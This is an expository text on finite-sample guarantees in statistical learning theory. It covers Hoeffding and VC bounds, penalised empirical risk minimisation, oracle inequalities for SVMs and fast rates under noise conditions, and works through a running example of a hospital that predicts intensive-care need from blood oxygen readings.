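# Finite-sample guarantees for classifiers under distribution shift

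## What a finite-sample guarantee says

Statistical learning theory studies how well a rule fitted to a limited set of examples will do on new ones. Its typical result is a finite-sample guarantee, an inequality that holds with a stated probability for a stated number of training examples, not only as that number goes to infinity. A classifier here is a rule that gives each input one of two labels. The guarantee bounds how often the classifier will err in future, or how much more often it will err than the best rule the same procedure could have picked. These guarantees rest on assumptions about where the training examples come from and where the classifier will be used. When those two sources differ, which is called distribution shift, the standard proof no longer establishes these bounds for the data the classifier will be used on.

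The theory began in Moscow, where Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis looked for conditions under which observed frequencies approach true probabilities for a whole family of events at once. They announced their results in a three-page note in 1968 and published the proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971). Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, points out that the 1968 note already gave the construction of learning algorithms as the reason for seeking these results. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, approached the subject from computation and introduced the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model, in which a learner must, with high probability, come close to the right answer.

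### Risk, training error and the best available classifier

Suppose a hospital wants to use a patient's blood oxygen reading x to predict whether the patient will need intensive care within a day (label 1) or not (label 0). An unknown distribution P models the stream of patients by assigning a probability to every combination of reading and outcome. The reading need not determine the outcome, so two patients with the same reading may have different labels.

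The risk of a classifier h, written R_P(h), is the probability that h mislabels a patient drawn from P. The hospital cannot compute this risk without knowing P, but it can compute the training error R̂(h), the fraction of its n recorded patients that h mislabels.

The Bayes classifier, which predicts the more probable label at every reading, has the lowest possible risk. Finding it would again require knowing P, so the theory usually compares a classifier with the best one in a fixed class. The hospital chooses this class before looking at the data. For instance, it might choose all rules of the form "predict 1 when x is below a", where a is any threshold. A classifier's excess risk is its risk minus the lowest risk in the class. A classifier can have almost no excess risk and still be poor, because every classifier in the class may have high risk. More data won't fix this, so the hospital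 would need a different class.

The obvious way to choose a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which takes the classifier in the class that makes the fewest training errors. Many methods also add a penalty for complexity. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) show why a class must be fixed at all, using the example of a classifier that memorises the sample. It repeats the recorded label for every input in the sample and predicts 0 everywhere else, so its training error is zero. But if inputs are spread evenly over a continuous region and the true label is 1 on half of that region, its risk is 1/2, the same as guessing at random. A low training error is therefore not by itself evidence of a low risk, and we need theory to establish when it is.

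### One classifier, chosen in advance

Suppose the hospital settles on a threshold of 90 before seeing any data, and then counts the errors on n patients. Write 1 for each error and 0 for each correct prediction. Each of these n numbers has expected value R_P(h), and the training error is their mean. The law of large numbers guarantees that the mean approaches R_P(h) eventually, but gives no speed. Hoeffding's inequality does:

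Pr( |R̂(h) − R_P(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The proof is short and uses independence in only one place. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026, preprint) gives it in a general form. Let Δ = R_P(h) − R̂(h), and fix any λ > 0.

1. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, gives Pr(Δ ≥ ε) ≤ E[exp(λΔ)] · exp(−λε).
2. Δ is a sum of n terms, one per patient, so exp(λΔ) is a product of n factors. If the patients are independent, the average of this product equals the product of the averages.
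3. Each term ranges over an interval of length 1/n, and for such a term Hoeffding's lemma caps the average factor at exp(λ²/8n²). The whole product is therefore at most exp(λ²/8n).
4. Setting λ = 4nε makes the bound as small as possible, and it comes out as exp(−2nε²). The same argument for deviations in the other direction accounts for the factor 2.

If we set the right-hand side equal to the failure probability δ and solve for ε, we find that the gap is at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.014.

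This is all the hospital needs if it sets aside 10,000 patients as a test set and fits its classifier on others. The fitted classifier does not depend on the held-out patients, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) separates this case from the one without a test set. The inequality does not apply to a classifier that the hospital picked because it did well on the same patients. ERM selects for low training error, which can result from luck as well as merit. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, the chance that at least one of them gets ten heads is about 62 per cent, although for any one person it is below 0.1 per cent.

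### A thousand classifiers at once

The remedy is to bound the gap for every classifier in the class simultaneously, so that it no longer matters which one ERM picks. For a finite class of M classifiers the union bound is enough: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Each classifier has a misleading training error with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²), so the probability that any of them does is at most 2M exp(−2nε²). Solving for ε as before gives

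ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

There are M = 1,000 thresholds from 0.1 to 100.0 in steps of 0.1. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(2M/δ) is ln(40,000), or about 10.6. Dividing by 2n = 20,000 and taking the square root gives about 0.023. So with probability at least 0.95, training error and risk differ by at most about 0.023 for all 1,000 thresholds simultaneously.

It remains to compare the chosen classifier, ĥ, with the classifier g that has the lowest risk in the class:

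R_P(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ R̂(g) + ε ≤ R_P(g) + 2ε

The outer two steps use the simultaneous bound. The middle step holds because ĥ has the fewest training errors. The excess risk of ĥ is therefore at most 2ε, about 0.046. If the best threshold mislabels 10 per cent of patients, the chosen one mislabels at most 14.6 per cent.

The gap depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so using a million thresholds instead of a thousand would raise it from 0.023 to just 0.030. Halving the gap, however, takes four times as many patients. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of the same width, of order 1/√n, for every classifier, whether it errs half the time or almost never. *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (2009) counts this as a drawback. Sharper inequalities give faster rates under extra conditions on P.

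The union bound is also loose because it ignores the overlap between failures. The thresholds 90.0 and 90.1 classify nearly every patient the same way, so a sample that gives a misleading error rate for one will usually give a misleading error rate for the other, and adding the two probabilities counts such samples twice.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

If the threshold may be any real number, M is infinite and the bound above is empty. Yet on n patients with different readings, thresholds can produce only n + 1 different labellings, because all that matters is where a falls among the sorted readings. Vapnik and Chervonenkis built their theorem on this count. They defined the growth function, G(n), as the largest number of labellings a class can produce on n inputs, and they compared the real sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size, so that only the behaviour of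 the class on 2n inputs matters. For n ≥ 2/ε², the probability that training error and risk differ by more than ε for any classifier in the class is at most

4 G(2n) exp(−nε²/8)

The VC dimension, d, controls the growth function. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds, which predict 1 when x is below a, have d = 1. They can give a single reading either label, depending on a, but they cannot give the lower of two readings 0 and the higher 1. Intervals on the line have VC dimension 2, and axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have 4. In these cases d equals the number of adjustable parameters, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a class of sine-based classifiers with one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

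Sauer's lemma supplies the link. Once n exceeds d + 1, G(n) is at most (en/d)^d, which grows like a power of n, whereas the number of all conceivable labellings is 2^n. So d ln(2en/d) can stand where ln M stood, and Gorriz writes the resulting gap as

√( (8/n) [ d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ) ] )

For thresholds, with n and δ as before, this bound is about 0.11. Its constants are loose. A computer that stores a in 64 bits can represent at most 2^64 thresholds, and the finite-class formula with M = 2^64 gives 0.049, though that figure, unlike the VC bound, depends on the machine's number format. A tighter analysis also removes the logarithmic factor. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state that the number of examples needed for a gap of ε lies between two constant multiples of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². The gap is therefore of order √((d + ln(1/δ))/n), with d replacing ln M.

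A finite VC dimension is also necessary. If a class can label some set of 2n inputs in every possible way, then n examples leave the labels of at least half the set undetermined. For any learner, there is therefore a distribution on which some classifier in the class makes no errors, but the learner's output has a risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

### What the probability covers

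The 0.95 in the example is a probability over draws of the training sample. If many hospitals each recorded their own 10,000 patients from the same P, on average at most 5 in 100 of them would get a sample on which some threshold's training error differs from its risk by more than 0.023. For any single hospital's sample, the inequality either holds or fails, and the hospital cannot tell which.

The user sets the failure probability, and van der Laan (2026) stresses in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* that the bound depends on it only logarithmically. In the example, lowering it from 0.05 to 0.001 widens the gap from 0.023 to 0.027. He contrasts such bounds with older asymptotic statements, which specify neither the constant in front of the rate nor the sample size from which the rate holds. A finite-sample bound specifies both for every P, so the hospital can use it without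 knowing its own distribution.

Risk is the probability that the classifier will mislabel the next patient, so a risk of 0.05 means that it will mislabel 5 in 100 future patients on average. The chance of a wrong label for a particular patient with a reading of 91 may be higher or lower, because errors can cluster. Suppose one patient in twenty has a chronic lung disease that makes low readings normal. A classifier that is wrong about all of these patients and right about everybody else has a risk of 0.05, the same as a classifier whose errors fall evenly on all patients. Even a very tight bound on R_P(h) cannot be used to tell these two classifiers apart.

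### Two uses of the i.i.d. assumption

These guarantees assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). In practice, this means that the training examples are independent of one another and that the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.

The proof of Hoeffding's inequality uses independence to turn the average of a product into a product of averages. Without independence, a large n can add very little information. Suppose the hospital draws one patient from P and copies the record 10,000 times. Every record has distribution P, but the training error can only be 0 or 1, and the sample contains no more information than one patient's record. Repeated readings from the same few people cause a milder form of this problem. So does cross-validation, where a learner trains and tests on rotating parts of one data set. Because the training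 parts overlap, Gorriz warns against multiplying the factors as if the parts were separate experiments.

The derivation does not assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. That assumption is needed only when someone interprets R_P(ĥ) as the error rate on future patients. If those patients come from another distribution Q, the derivation still holds for R_P, but the hospital now cares about R_Q, and nothing so far connects the two. Suppose all training readings are 85 or above, and all readings in a new ward are at least 50 but below 85. The thresholds 50 and 85 both label every training patient 0, so their training errors are identical for any n. They disagree about every patient in the new ward, so their risks there add up to 1, and at least one of them is wrong at least half the time. No number of additional records from P would help to choose between them. What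 would help depends on the kind of shift and on what the hospital is willing to assume about it.

Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose each patient i comes from a separate distribution P_i, with all patients still independent. Step 3 of the proof still applies because it bounds each factor separately, and *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026), a preprint, states Hoeffding's inequality for data that are independent but not identically distributed. An exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David gives the resulting guarantee for a finite class of M classifiers, one of which produces the true labels. The probability that some classifier fits the training data perfectly and yet has a risk above ε is at most M exp(−εn), where risk is measured on the average of P_1, …, P_n. A hospital that collected its records over a full year would thus have a guarantee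 for a patient drawn at random from that year's mixture of seasons, but not for the patients who arrive next January.

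## Penalised empirical risk minimisation and oracle inequalities

The bounds above apply to a class that the hospital has already fixed. Choosing the class is a separate problem, because a larger class usually contains a better classifier but makes that classifier harder to find. The amount by which the learned classifier's risk exceeds the Bayes classifier's is a sum of two parts:

[ lowest risk in the class − Bayes risk ] + [ R_P(ĥ) − lowest risk in the class ]

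The first bracket is called the approximation error, and the second is the excess risk defined earlier, also known as the estimation error. If the hospital supplements its blood-oxygen thresholds with rules that use age and pulse, the approximation error cannot rise, but the bound on the estimation error rises with ln M or d. Training error alone is not enough to choose between the classes, because when one class contains another, the larger always fits the training data at least as well, and so plain ERM never favours the smaller.

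### A penalty for each class

Penalised ERM charges each class for its size. The hospital lists its classes, numbered k = 1, 2, and so on, and gives each a penalty pen(k). In every class the learner finds the classifier ĥ_k with the fewest training errors. It then picks the class k̂ with the smallest value of

R̂(ĥ_k) + pen(k)

and outputs ĥ, the classifier it found in that class. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, training error and risk differ by at most pen(k) for every classifier in class k, and for all k simultaneously. Write g_k for the classifier with the lowest risk in class k. Then for any k:

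1. R_P(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + pen(k̂), because the penalty covers the gap in the chosen class.
2. R̂(ĥ) + pen(k̂) ≤ R̂(ĥ_k) + pen(k), because k̂ minimises the penalised error.
3. R̂(ĥ_k) + pen(k) ≤ R̂(g_k) + pen(k), because ĥ_k has the fewest training errors in class k.
4. R̂(g_k) + pen(k) ≤ R_P(g_k) + 2 pen(k), because the penalty covers the gap in class k.

Since this holds for every k,

R_P(ĥ) ≤ min over k of [ R_P(g_k) + 2 pen(k) ]

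This is the basic oracle inequality, named after an imaginary adviser who knows P. Koltchinskii (2006), in his *2004 IMS Medallion Lecture*, describes an oracle who could tell the statistician which class to use. Even without an oracle, the learner's risk is no higher than the smallest of these sums.

In an example with three finite classes and n = 5,000, a total failure probability of 0.05 is split equally among the classes. The penalty is then the finite-class formula for the gap.

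| Classifiers in the class | Best risk | Penalty | Best risk plus twice the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.027 | 0.253 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.034 | 0.188 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.043 | 0.196 |

With probability at least 0.95, the learned classifier mislabels at most 18.8 per cent of patients. This guarantee comes from the middle class. The largest class contains a slightly better classifier, but with 5,000 patients its extra penalty outweighs the difference. With about 16,000 patients or more, the largest class would give the smallest sum of error and penalty. Splitting the failure probability three ways raises the middle class's penalty only from 0.033 to 0.034.

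The learner may pick a different class from the one that sets the guarantee. Suppose the lowest training errors in the three classes are 0.195, 0.115 and 0.098. Adding the penalties gives 0.222, 0.149 and 0.141, so the learner takes its classifier from the largest class. By step 1 of the proof, that classifier's risk is at most 0.141, which the hospital can compute from its own records. It cannot compute the guarantee of 0.188, because it does not know the best risk in each class. The oracle inequality describes the quality of the procedure before any data come in.

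Lugosi and Wegkamp (2004), in *Complexity regularization via localized random penalties*, prove the inequality under a weaker condition. The penalty has to cover the gap only for ĥ_k and g_k, not for the whole class. Because g_k does not depend on the sample, Hoeffding's inequality for a single classifier is enough for it. In the example, this replaces the second penalty in step 4 with 0.022 and lowers the guarantee from 0.188 to about 0.175. The largest class now determines the guarantee, by a margin of 0.001, although the learning procedure is unchanged. On average over samples, the training error of g_k equals its risk, so Lugosi and Wegkamp's bound on the expected risk contains the penalty only once, plus a term of order 1/n².

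Their result also allows an infinite list of classes, provided the failure probability allotted to class k falls like 1/k², which keeps the total finite. Structural risk minimisation, as Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced it, has this form. Its penalty is a constant times √((ln G_k(2n) + ln k)/n), where G_k is the growth function of class k.

### The support vector machine as penalised ERM

Finding the classifier with the fewest training errors is computationally intractable for most rich classes. The support vector machine (SVM) avoids the problem by replacing the count of errors with a convex loss, which a computer can minimise efficiently. It labels patients −1 and +1, and fits a score f(x) whose sign is the prediction. The hinge loss for a patient with label y is max(0, 1 − y f(x)). If y is +1, a score of 2 costs nothing, a score of 0.3 costs 0.7, and a score of −1 costs 2. The SVM minimises

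(1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i)) + λ‖f‖²

over functions built from a kernel k(x, x′), which measures how similar two inputs are. The norm ‖f‖ limits how large a score can be: if k(x, x) is at most 1 for every x, then |f(x)| is at most ‖f‖. The user chooses λ.

Blanchard, Bousquet and Massart (2008), in *Statistical performance of support vector machines*, rewrite this minimisation in two stages. For each radius R, find the function with the lowest training loss among those with norm at most R, and add λR². Then choose the R with the smallest total. The answer is the same function as before, so the SVM is penalised ERM over a continuous family of nested classes, with λR² as the penalty. (They leave out the constant offset that most SVMs add to the score in practice, to avoid technical difficulties.)

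Low hinge loss matters only if it leads to few errors. At a reading where 80 per cent of patients have label +1, the Bayes classifier predicts +1 and errs with probability 0.2, while the opposite prediction errs with probability 0.8, an excess of 0.6. The best score there is +1, with an expected hinge loss of 0.4. Any score of zero or below has an expected hinge loss of at least 1, so its excess is also at least 0.6. At every reading, the excess hinge loss is at least as large as the excess probability of error, so an SVM's risk exceeds the Bayes classifier's by no more than its expected hinge loss exceeds the lowest possible. This lowest possible loss is taken over all functions, and within a restricted class the function with the lowest hinge loss need not be the one with the fewest errors.

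Let H(f) be the expected hinge loss under P and H* its lowest value over the functions that the kernel generates. The approximation part of the SVM's error is

A(λ) = min over f of [ λ‖f‖² + H(f) ] − H*

which goes to zero as λ does. *Generative and Latent Mean Map Kernels* (2010) restates a theorem from Steinwart and Christmann's textbook on SVMs that adds the estimation part. With probability at least 1 − δ,

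λ‖f̂‖² + H(f̂) − H* < A(λ) + 4s + (λ^(−1/2) + 1) √( 2 ln(2N/δ) / n )

The last two terms come from the finite-class argument. The zero function has a hinge loss of 1 on every patient, so the minimiser f̂ must satisfy λ‖f̂‖² ≤ 1, which gives ‖f̂‖ ≤ λ^(−1/2). Every function within that norm bound has a hinge loss of at most λ^(−1/2) + 1. There are infinitely many such functions, but each is within s of one of the N functions in a finite grid. The last term is the 2ε of the finite-class bound, with N in place of M and multiplied by the range of the loss, and 4s accounts for the error from rounding to the grid.

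Reducing one part requires a smaller λ, while reducing the other requires a larger one. Suppose ln(2N/δ) is 23 and n is a million. The last term is then 0.075 for λ = 0.01 and at least 0.69 for λ = 0.0001, or larger if we account for N growing as λ falls. Even when both parts vanish, H* may exceed the hinge loss of the Bayes classifier, unless the kernel generates functions arbitrarily close to that classifier.

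Blanchard and colleagues found that a penalty proportional to ‖f‖, rather than its square, is enough for an oracle inequality when the label probabilities stay away from 1/2. The usual squared penalty may therefore be heavier than necessary, though they had no lower bound showing that it does worse. Their minimum penalty does not depend on how well the kernel can approximate the Bayes classifier, so the user need not know this in advance. A 2026 preprint, *Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification*, adapts another of Steinwart and Christmann's oracle inequalities to inputs that are themselves distributions, which the learner sees only through samples.

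### Exact and nonexact inequalities

The basic oracle inequality multiplies the best risk in each class by 1. Lecué and Mendelson (2012), in *General nonexact oracle inequalities for classes with a subexponential envelope*, call such inequalities exact. A nonexact inequality has the form

R_P(ĥ) ≤ C · (lowest risk in the class) + remainder

with C above 1. In exchange for the factor, the remainder can shrink much faster. Lecué and Mendelson give the example of a finite class of M bounded functions under squared loss. For any fixed C above 1, ERM satisfies a nonexact inequality with a remainder of order (ln M)/n. Yet there are finite classes for which, with at least some constant probability, ERM cannot satisfy an exact inequality with a remainder better than a multiple of √((ln M)/n). For classifiers of VC dimension d they obtain a nonexact remainder of order d ln(en/d)/n whatever P is. The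 exact remainder lies between about √(d/n) and d/n, ignoring logarithms, and where it lies depends on how P relates to the class.

A classifier's errors vary less when it makes few of them, and this is where the faster remainder comes from. Bernstein's inequality, unlike Hoeffding's, uses the variance, which for a classifier with risk r is at most r. With probability at least 1 − exp(−t), the gap in either given direction is at most

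√(2rt/n) + t/(3n)

For any a > 0, the square root is at most ar + t/(2an). The slow term has thus become a fraction a of the risk itself, plus something of order 1/n. If we use this bound in place of Hoeffding's for a class of M classifiers, with t = ln(2M/δ) and a = 1/21, and collect the terms, we get

R_P(ĥ) ≤ 1.1 · (lowest risk in the class) + 22.75 t/n

For M = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the remainder is about 241/n in the nonexact bound, compared with 4.6/√n in the exact bound. If the lowest risk is 0.12, the factor of 1.1 adds 0.012 to the nonexact bound, however large n is. The nonexact bound is smaller from about 4,000 to about 100,000 patients. With 10,000 patients, it is 0.036 above the lowest risk, and the exact bound is 0.046 above. With a million patients, the figures are 0.012 and 0.005.

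The effect of the factor of 1.1 depends on the lowest risk. If that risk is 0.001, a tenth of it is negligible. If every label is a fair coin toss, every classifier has risk 0.5, and a guarantee of 0.55 plus a remainder holds without any learning. Lecué and Mendelson note that their fast remainder covers this case too, but they regard exact inequalities as more valuable. With squared loss, a function's risk equals its squared distance from the true regression function plus the noise variance. In an exact inequality, the noise variance cancels from both sides, leaving a bound on the squared distance. With a factor of 1.1, a tenth of the noise variance remains in the bound.

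A constant factor loosens the bound less when it multiplies only the excess over the Bayes risk than when it multiplies the whole risk. Suppose the Bayes risk is 0.10 and the best risk in the class is 0.12. Doubling the best risk gives 0.24, whereas doubling only its excess over the Bayes risk gives 0.14, and the extra 0.02 shrinks to zero as richer classes approach the Bayes classifier. The factor of 2 in Blanchard and colleagues' SVM bound multiplies the excess hinge loss, and raising the penalty can bring this factor arbitrarily close to 1.

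Exact inequalities with fast remainders exist under extra conditions. Alquier, Cottet and Lecué (2017), in *Estimation bounds and sharp oracle inequalities of regularized procedures*, prove them for penalised ERM with several losses, including the hinge loss, under a Bernstein condition. This condition limits how far a function with small excess risk can be from the best one. Bartlett and Mendelson (2006), in their *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"*, point out that if the hospital selects among several classes and each contains the one before it, suitable bounds on the excess risk within each class lead directly to an oracle inequality with a factor of 1.

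### Constants that are too large to use

Because the penalty is part of the algorithm, an overly cautious constant in the theorem can change which classifier the learner outputs, as well as weaken the guarantee. In the earlier example, the three training errors were 0.195, 0.115 and 0.098. If all the penalties are multiplied by 11, the learner now chooses the class of ten classifiers, with a training error of 0.195, even though 0.115 was available.

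Constants in the general theory are often much worse than that. The model selection theorem behind Blanchard and colleagues' SVM result requires a penalty of at least 250K times a complexity term, plus a term of order 1/n, and the factor in the resulting oracle inequality is (K + 0.2)/(K − 1). A factor of 2 requires K = 2.2 and so a multiplier of 550, while a factor of 1.1 requires a multiplier of 3,250. If the complexity term is 0.002, a multiplier of 550 gives a penalty of 1.1, which is higher than the risk of a classifier that is always wrong. Blanchard and colleagues concede in the same paper that explicit confidence intervals for a classifier's risk are "*never* sharp enough to be of practical interest". Blanchard and Massart (2006), in *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"*, had already written, "caricaturing a little", of a "beautiful, yet not very useful, theory". They added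 that some penalties contain constants that depend on the unknown distribution, so the user cannot set them.

Penalties based on the growth function must hold for every distribution, so they are loose for many. An alternative is to compute the penalty from the data. A Rademacher penalty does this by measuring how well the class can fit noise on the actual sample. Each patient gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and each classifier gets the sum of the signs of the patients it mislabels, divided by n. The penalty is the largest such value in the class, averaged over many draws of the signs. This average is about 1/2 for a class that can produce any pattern of errors and close to 0 for a very small class. Lugosi and Wegkamp refine the penalty by searching only among classifiers with few training errors, since ERM would never output the others. Their remainder is of order 1/n, up to logarithms, when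 the best risk in a class is zero.

The constants still matter. Lugosi and Wegkamp also give a simpler penalty that combines the growth function with the lowest training error in the class. For the class of 1,000 classifiers in the example, this penalty is 0.029 if the lowest training error is zero and 0.075 if it is 0.12. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.048 in both cases at the same failure probability, which is far below 0.05.

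Blanchard and Massart suggest finding the constant by experiment. ERM minimises training error, so the training error of ĥ_k is lower than that of g_k by an amount v. A penalty smaller than v does not offset this advantage, and the learner tends to select the largest classes. An ideal penalty would be v plus the excess risk of ĥ_k within its class, and they conjecture that these two quantities are about equal on average. If so, the ideal penalty is about twice the smallest workable one. To apply the rule, the hospital sets the penalty to α times the number of parameters, finds the smallest α at which the learner does not select very large classes, and doubles it. Proofs for regression with Gaussian noise support the rule, but Blanchard and Massart had none for classification. The preprint *Concentration inequalities and cut-off phenomena for penalized model selection* (2025) extends the Gaussian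 oracle inequality to a setting built on random signs, still for least-squares regression.

The other reply is to drop the penalty and use hold-out selection. The hospital fits one classifier per class on part of its data and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the rest. This method has no constant to set, so large constants in the analysis don't affect which classifier it selects. Blanchard and Massart prove an oracle inequality for it in half a page. The remainder grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, not with the size of their classes, and automatically shrinks when the labels are less noisy. They found it "somewhat disappointing" that such a crude method works so well, and saw no theoretical grounds for claiming that penalties improve on it.

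Hold-out selection leaves less data for training, and the classifier it selects can change considerably with how the data are split. Practitioners therefore prefer cross-validation, which was harder to analyse. Blanchard and Massart favour keeping penalties mainly because hold-out selection and cross-validation may fail when the examples are independent but not identically distributed. If the hospital fits its classifiers on winter patients and compares them on summer patients, it will select the one that does best in summer, even if it plans to use that classifier in winter.

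## Fast rates and the noise conditions behind them

The exact oracle inequalities above have a remainder of order 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many patients. For some distributions, twice as many are enough. This is easiest to prove in the realisable case, where some classifier in the class makes no errors.

### When some classifier is perfect

In the realisable case, ERM always returns a classifier with no training errors. A classifier with risk above ε labels n independent patients correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than exp(−εn). For a class of M classifiers, the union bound then gives the M exp(−εn) of the first section. Setting this equal to δ gives

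ε = ln(M/δ) / n

For M = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.001, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gave 0.046. In *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* (2015), Van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues trace both rates to a 1974 book in which Vapnik and Chervonenkis called the realisable case "optimistic" and the general case "pessimistic".

As in the nonexact inequalities, the faster rate comes from the smaller variance of rare errors. With 10,000 patients, the standard deviation of the training error is 0.005 for a classifier with risk 0.5 and about 0.0003 for one with risk 0.001.

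ERM can achieve a fast rate even when the risk is not low, because it only compares classifiers with one another. Let g again be the classifier with the lowest risk in the class. A patient whom h and g label the same way adds equally to both error counts, so only patients on whom they disagree can make h look better than g by chance. If they disagree on 1 per cent of patients, the difference between their training errors has a standard deviation of at most 0.001, even if each mislabels 30 per cent. ERM therefore has a fast rate if every classifier that is almost as good as g also agrees with g on almost every patient. Noise conditions are assumptions on P that guarantee this agreement.

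### Massart, Mammen-Tsybakov and Bernstein

η(x) is the probability of label 1 at reading x. Predicting the less probable label at x instead of the more probable one raises the chance of error there by |2η(x) − 1|. The excess risk of h over the Bayes classifier is the average of this increase over all patients, counting it as zero for those on whom the two classifiers agree.

Massart's condition, as *Localization of VC Classes* (2016) defines it, requires the class to contain the Bayes classifier and |2η(x) − 1| to be at least some positive constant γ for almost every patient. If γ = 0.6, the more probable label for each of these patients has a probability of at least 0.8. When a classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier on such a patient, its probability of error is at least γ higher, so the probability of disagreement is at most the excess risk divided by γ.

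The Mammen-Tsybakov margin condition allows some patients to have η(x) near 1/2, provided they are rare. It requires the probability that |2η(x) − 1| ≤ t to be at most C t^α for every t > 0, where α is an exponent and C is a constant. Suppose h has excess risk E over the Bayes classifier. The two classifiers disagree at readings where |2η(x) − 1| ≤ t with probability at most C t^α. Every other disagreement raises the conditional error by more than t, so these disagreements have probability at most E/t. Choosing t = E^(1/(1+α)) makes the two bounds the same order and gives a total probability of disagreement of at most (C + 1) E^(α/(1+α)).

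If readings are spread evenly around a threshold of 90, α depends on how η crosses 1/2 there. If η jumps across 1/2, α is infinite, which is Massart's case. If η crosses in a straight line, α = 1, and if it flattens out at 1/2 like a cubic, α = 1/3.

The Bernstein condition replaces the Bayes classifier with g, the best classifier in the class. For some β between 0 and 1 and some constant B, every h in the class must satisfy

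Pr( h(x) ≠ g(x) ) ≤ B · [ R_P(h) − R_P(g) ]^β

Van Erven and colleagues state the Bernstein condition for general losses, with the average squared difference between the two losses on the left side of the inequality. When the loss counts errors, that average is the probability that the two classifiers disagree. With β = 0 and B = 1, the condition always holds, so it gives no information. If the class contains the Bayes classifier, the margin condition implies the Bernstein condition with β = α/(1 + α), so the three curves above have β = 1, 1/2 and 1/4.

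When the Bayes classifier is outside the class, one of the two conditions can hold without the other. Suppose readings are spread evenly between 80 and 100, and a patient needs intensive care exactly when the reading is below 90 or above 99. The hospital uses only thresholds. The best threshold is 90, with a risk of 0.05, while the Bayes classifier has zero risk but is not a threshold. The Bernstein condition still holds, with β = 1 and B = 1.25. Moving the threshold to 91 changes the label of 5 per cent of patients and adds 0.05 to the risk. The ratio of disagreement to excess risk is largest for a threshold of 100, which disagrees with 90 on half the patients and has an excess risk of 0.40.

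If 95 replaces 99, a threshold of 90 is wrong for everyone above 95, and a threshold of 100 is wrong for everyone between 90 and 95, so each has a risk of 0.25. They disagree on half the patients although neither has any excess risk, so the Bernstein condition fails for every β above 0. It fails because the class has two very different best members, even though the labels contain no noise. If P shifts by an amount of order 1/√n, so that slightly more patients fall between 90 and 95, then 100 becomes the worse threshold by that amount, but ERM will still often choose it.

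### Solving the self-referring bound

Let E be the excess risk of the ERM classifier ĥ over g, and let t = ln(M/δ). Under the Bernstein condition:

1. ĥ has no more training errors than g. E is therefore no larger than the gap between the true difference in risk and the observed difference in training error.
2. On a single patient, the difference between the errors of ĥ and g is −1, 0 or 1, and it is 0 whenever they agree. Its variance is therefore at most Pr(ĥ ≠ g), which is at most B E^β.
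3. Bernstein's inequality, combined with the union bound over the class, then gives E ≤ √(2B E^β t/n) + 2t/(3n).
4. E appears on both sides. When the square root is the larger term, dividing by E^(β/2) shows that E is at most of order (2Bt/n)^(1/(2−β)).

We can also solve the bound by applying step 3 repeatedly. In the example with the cut-off at 99, with M = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the probability of disagreement is at most 1, so step 3 gives E ≤ 0.045. This limits the probability of disagreement to 1.25 × 0.045, or about 0.056, and step 3 then gives E ≤ 0.011. The next round gives 0.006, and the bound eventually converges to 0.0037. The repetition does not increase the failure probability, because every round uses the same inequality.

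For a class with VC dimension d, a multiple of d times a logarithm replaces ln M, and the rate is (d/n)^(1/(2−β)) up to logarithmic factors. The table omits these factors and all constants.

| β | Order of the excess risk | Value for d = 10, n = 10,000 | Increase in n that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (d/n)^(1/2) | 0.032 | 4 times |
| 1/2 | (d/n)^(2/3) | 0.01 | 2.8 times |
| 1 | d/n | 0.001 | 2 times |

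Van der Laan gives a short version of the same argument, but cautions that a 1/n rate is generally unattainable for nonparametric classes, because bounding the gap for all their members at once adds complexity terms.

Logarithms matter at these sample sizes. Under Massart's condition, Massart and Nédélec's bound in *Risk bounds for statistical learning* is a constant times the smaller of √(d/n) and

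(d/(nγ)) · [ 1 + ln(nγ²/d) ]

Without the constant, the second expression is 0.008 for γ = 1 and 0.011 for γ = 0.6, compared with 0.032 for the slow rate. For γ = 0.1 it is 0.033, so a gap this small brings no improvement at 10,000 patients. With a million patients, the same gap lowers the bound from 0.0032 to 0.0008.

When β = 1, the probability that h makes at least s fewer training errors than the Bayes classifier falls exponentially in s. Suppose Massart's condition holds with γ = 0.6. When h and the Bayes classifier disagree, the Bayes classifier is then at least four times as likely to be right. The probability that h makes at least s fewer training errors is therefore at most 4^(−s), whatever the sample size n. For s = 5 this is about 0.001. Van Erven and colleagues call the general form of this property the central condition, and prove that for bounded losses it is equivalent to the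 Bernstein condition with β = 1, up to constants.

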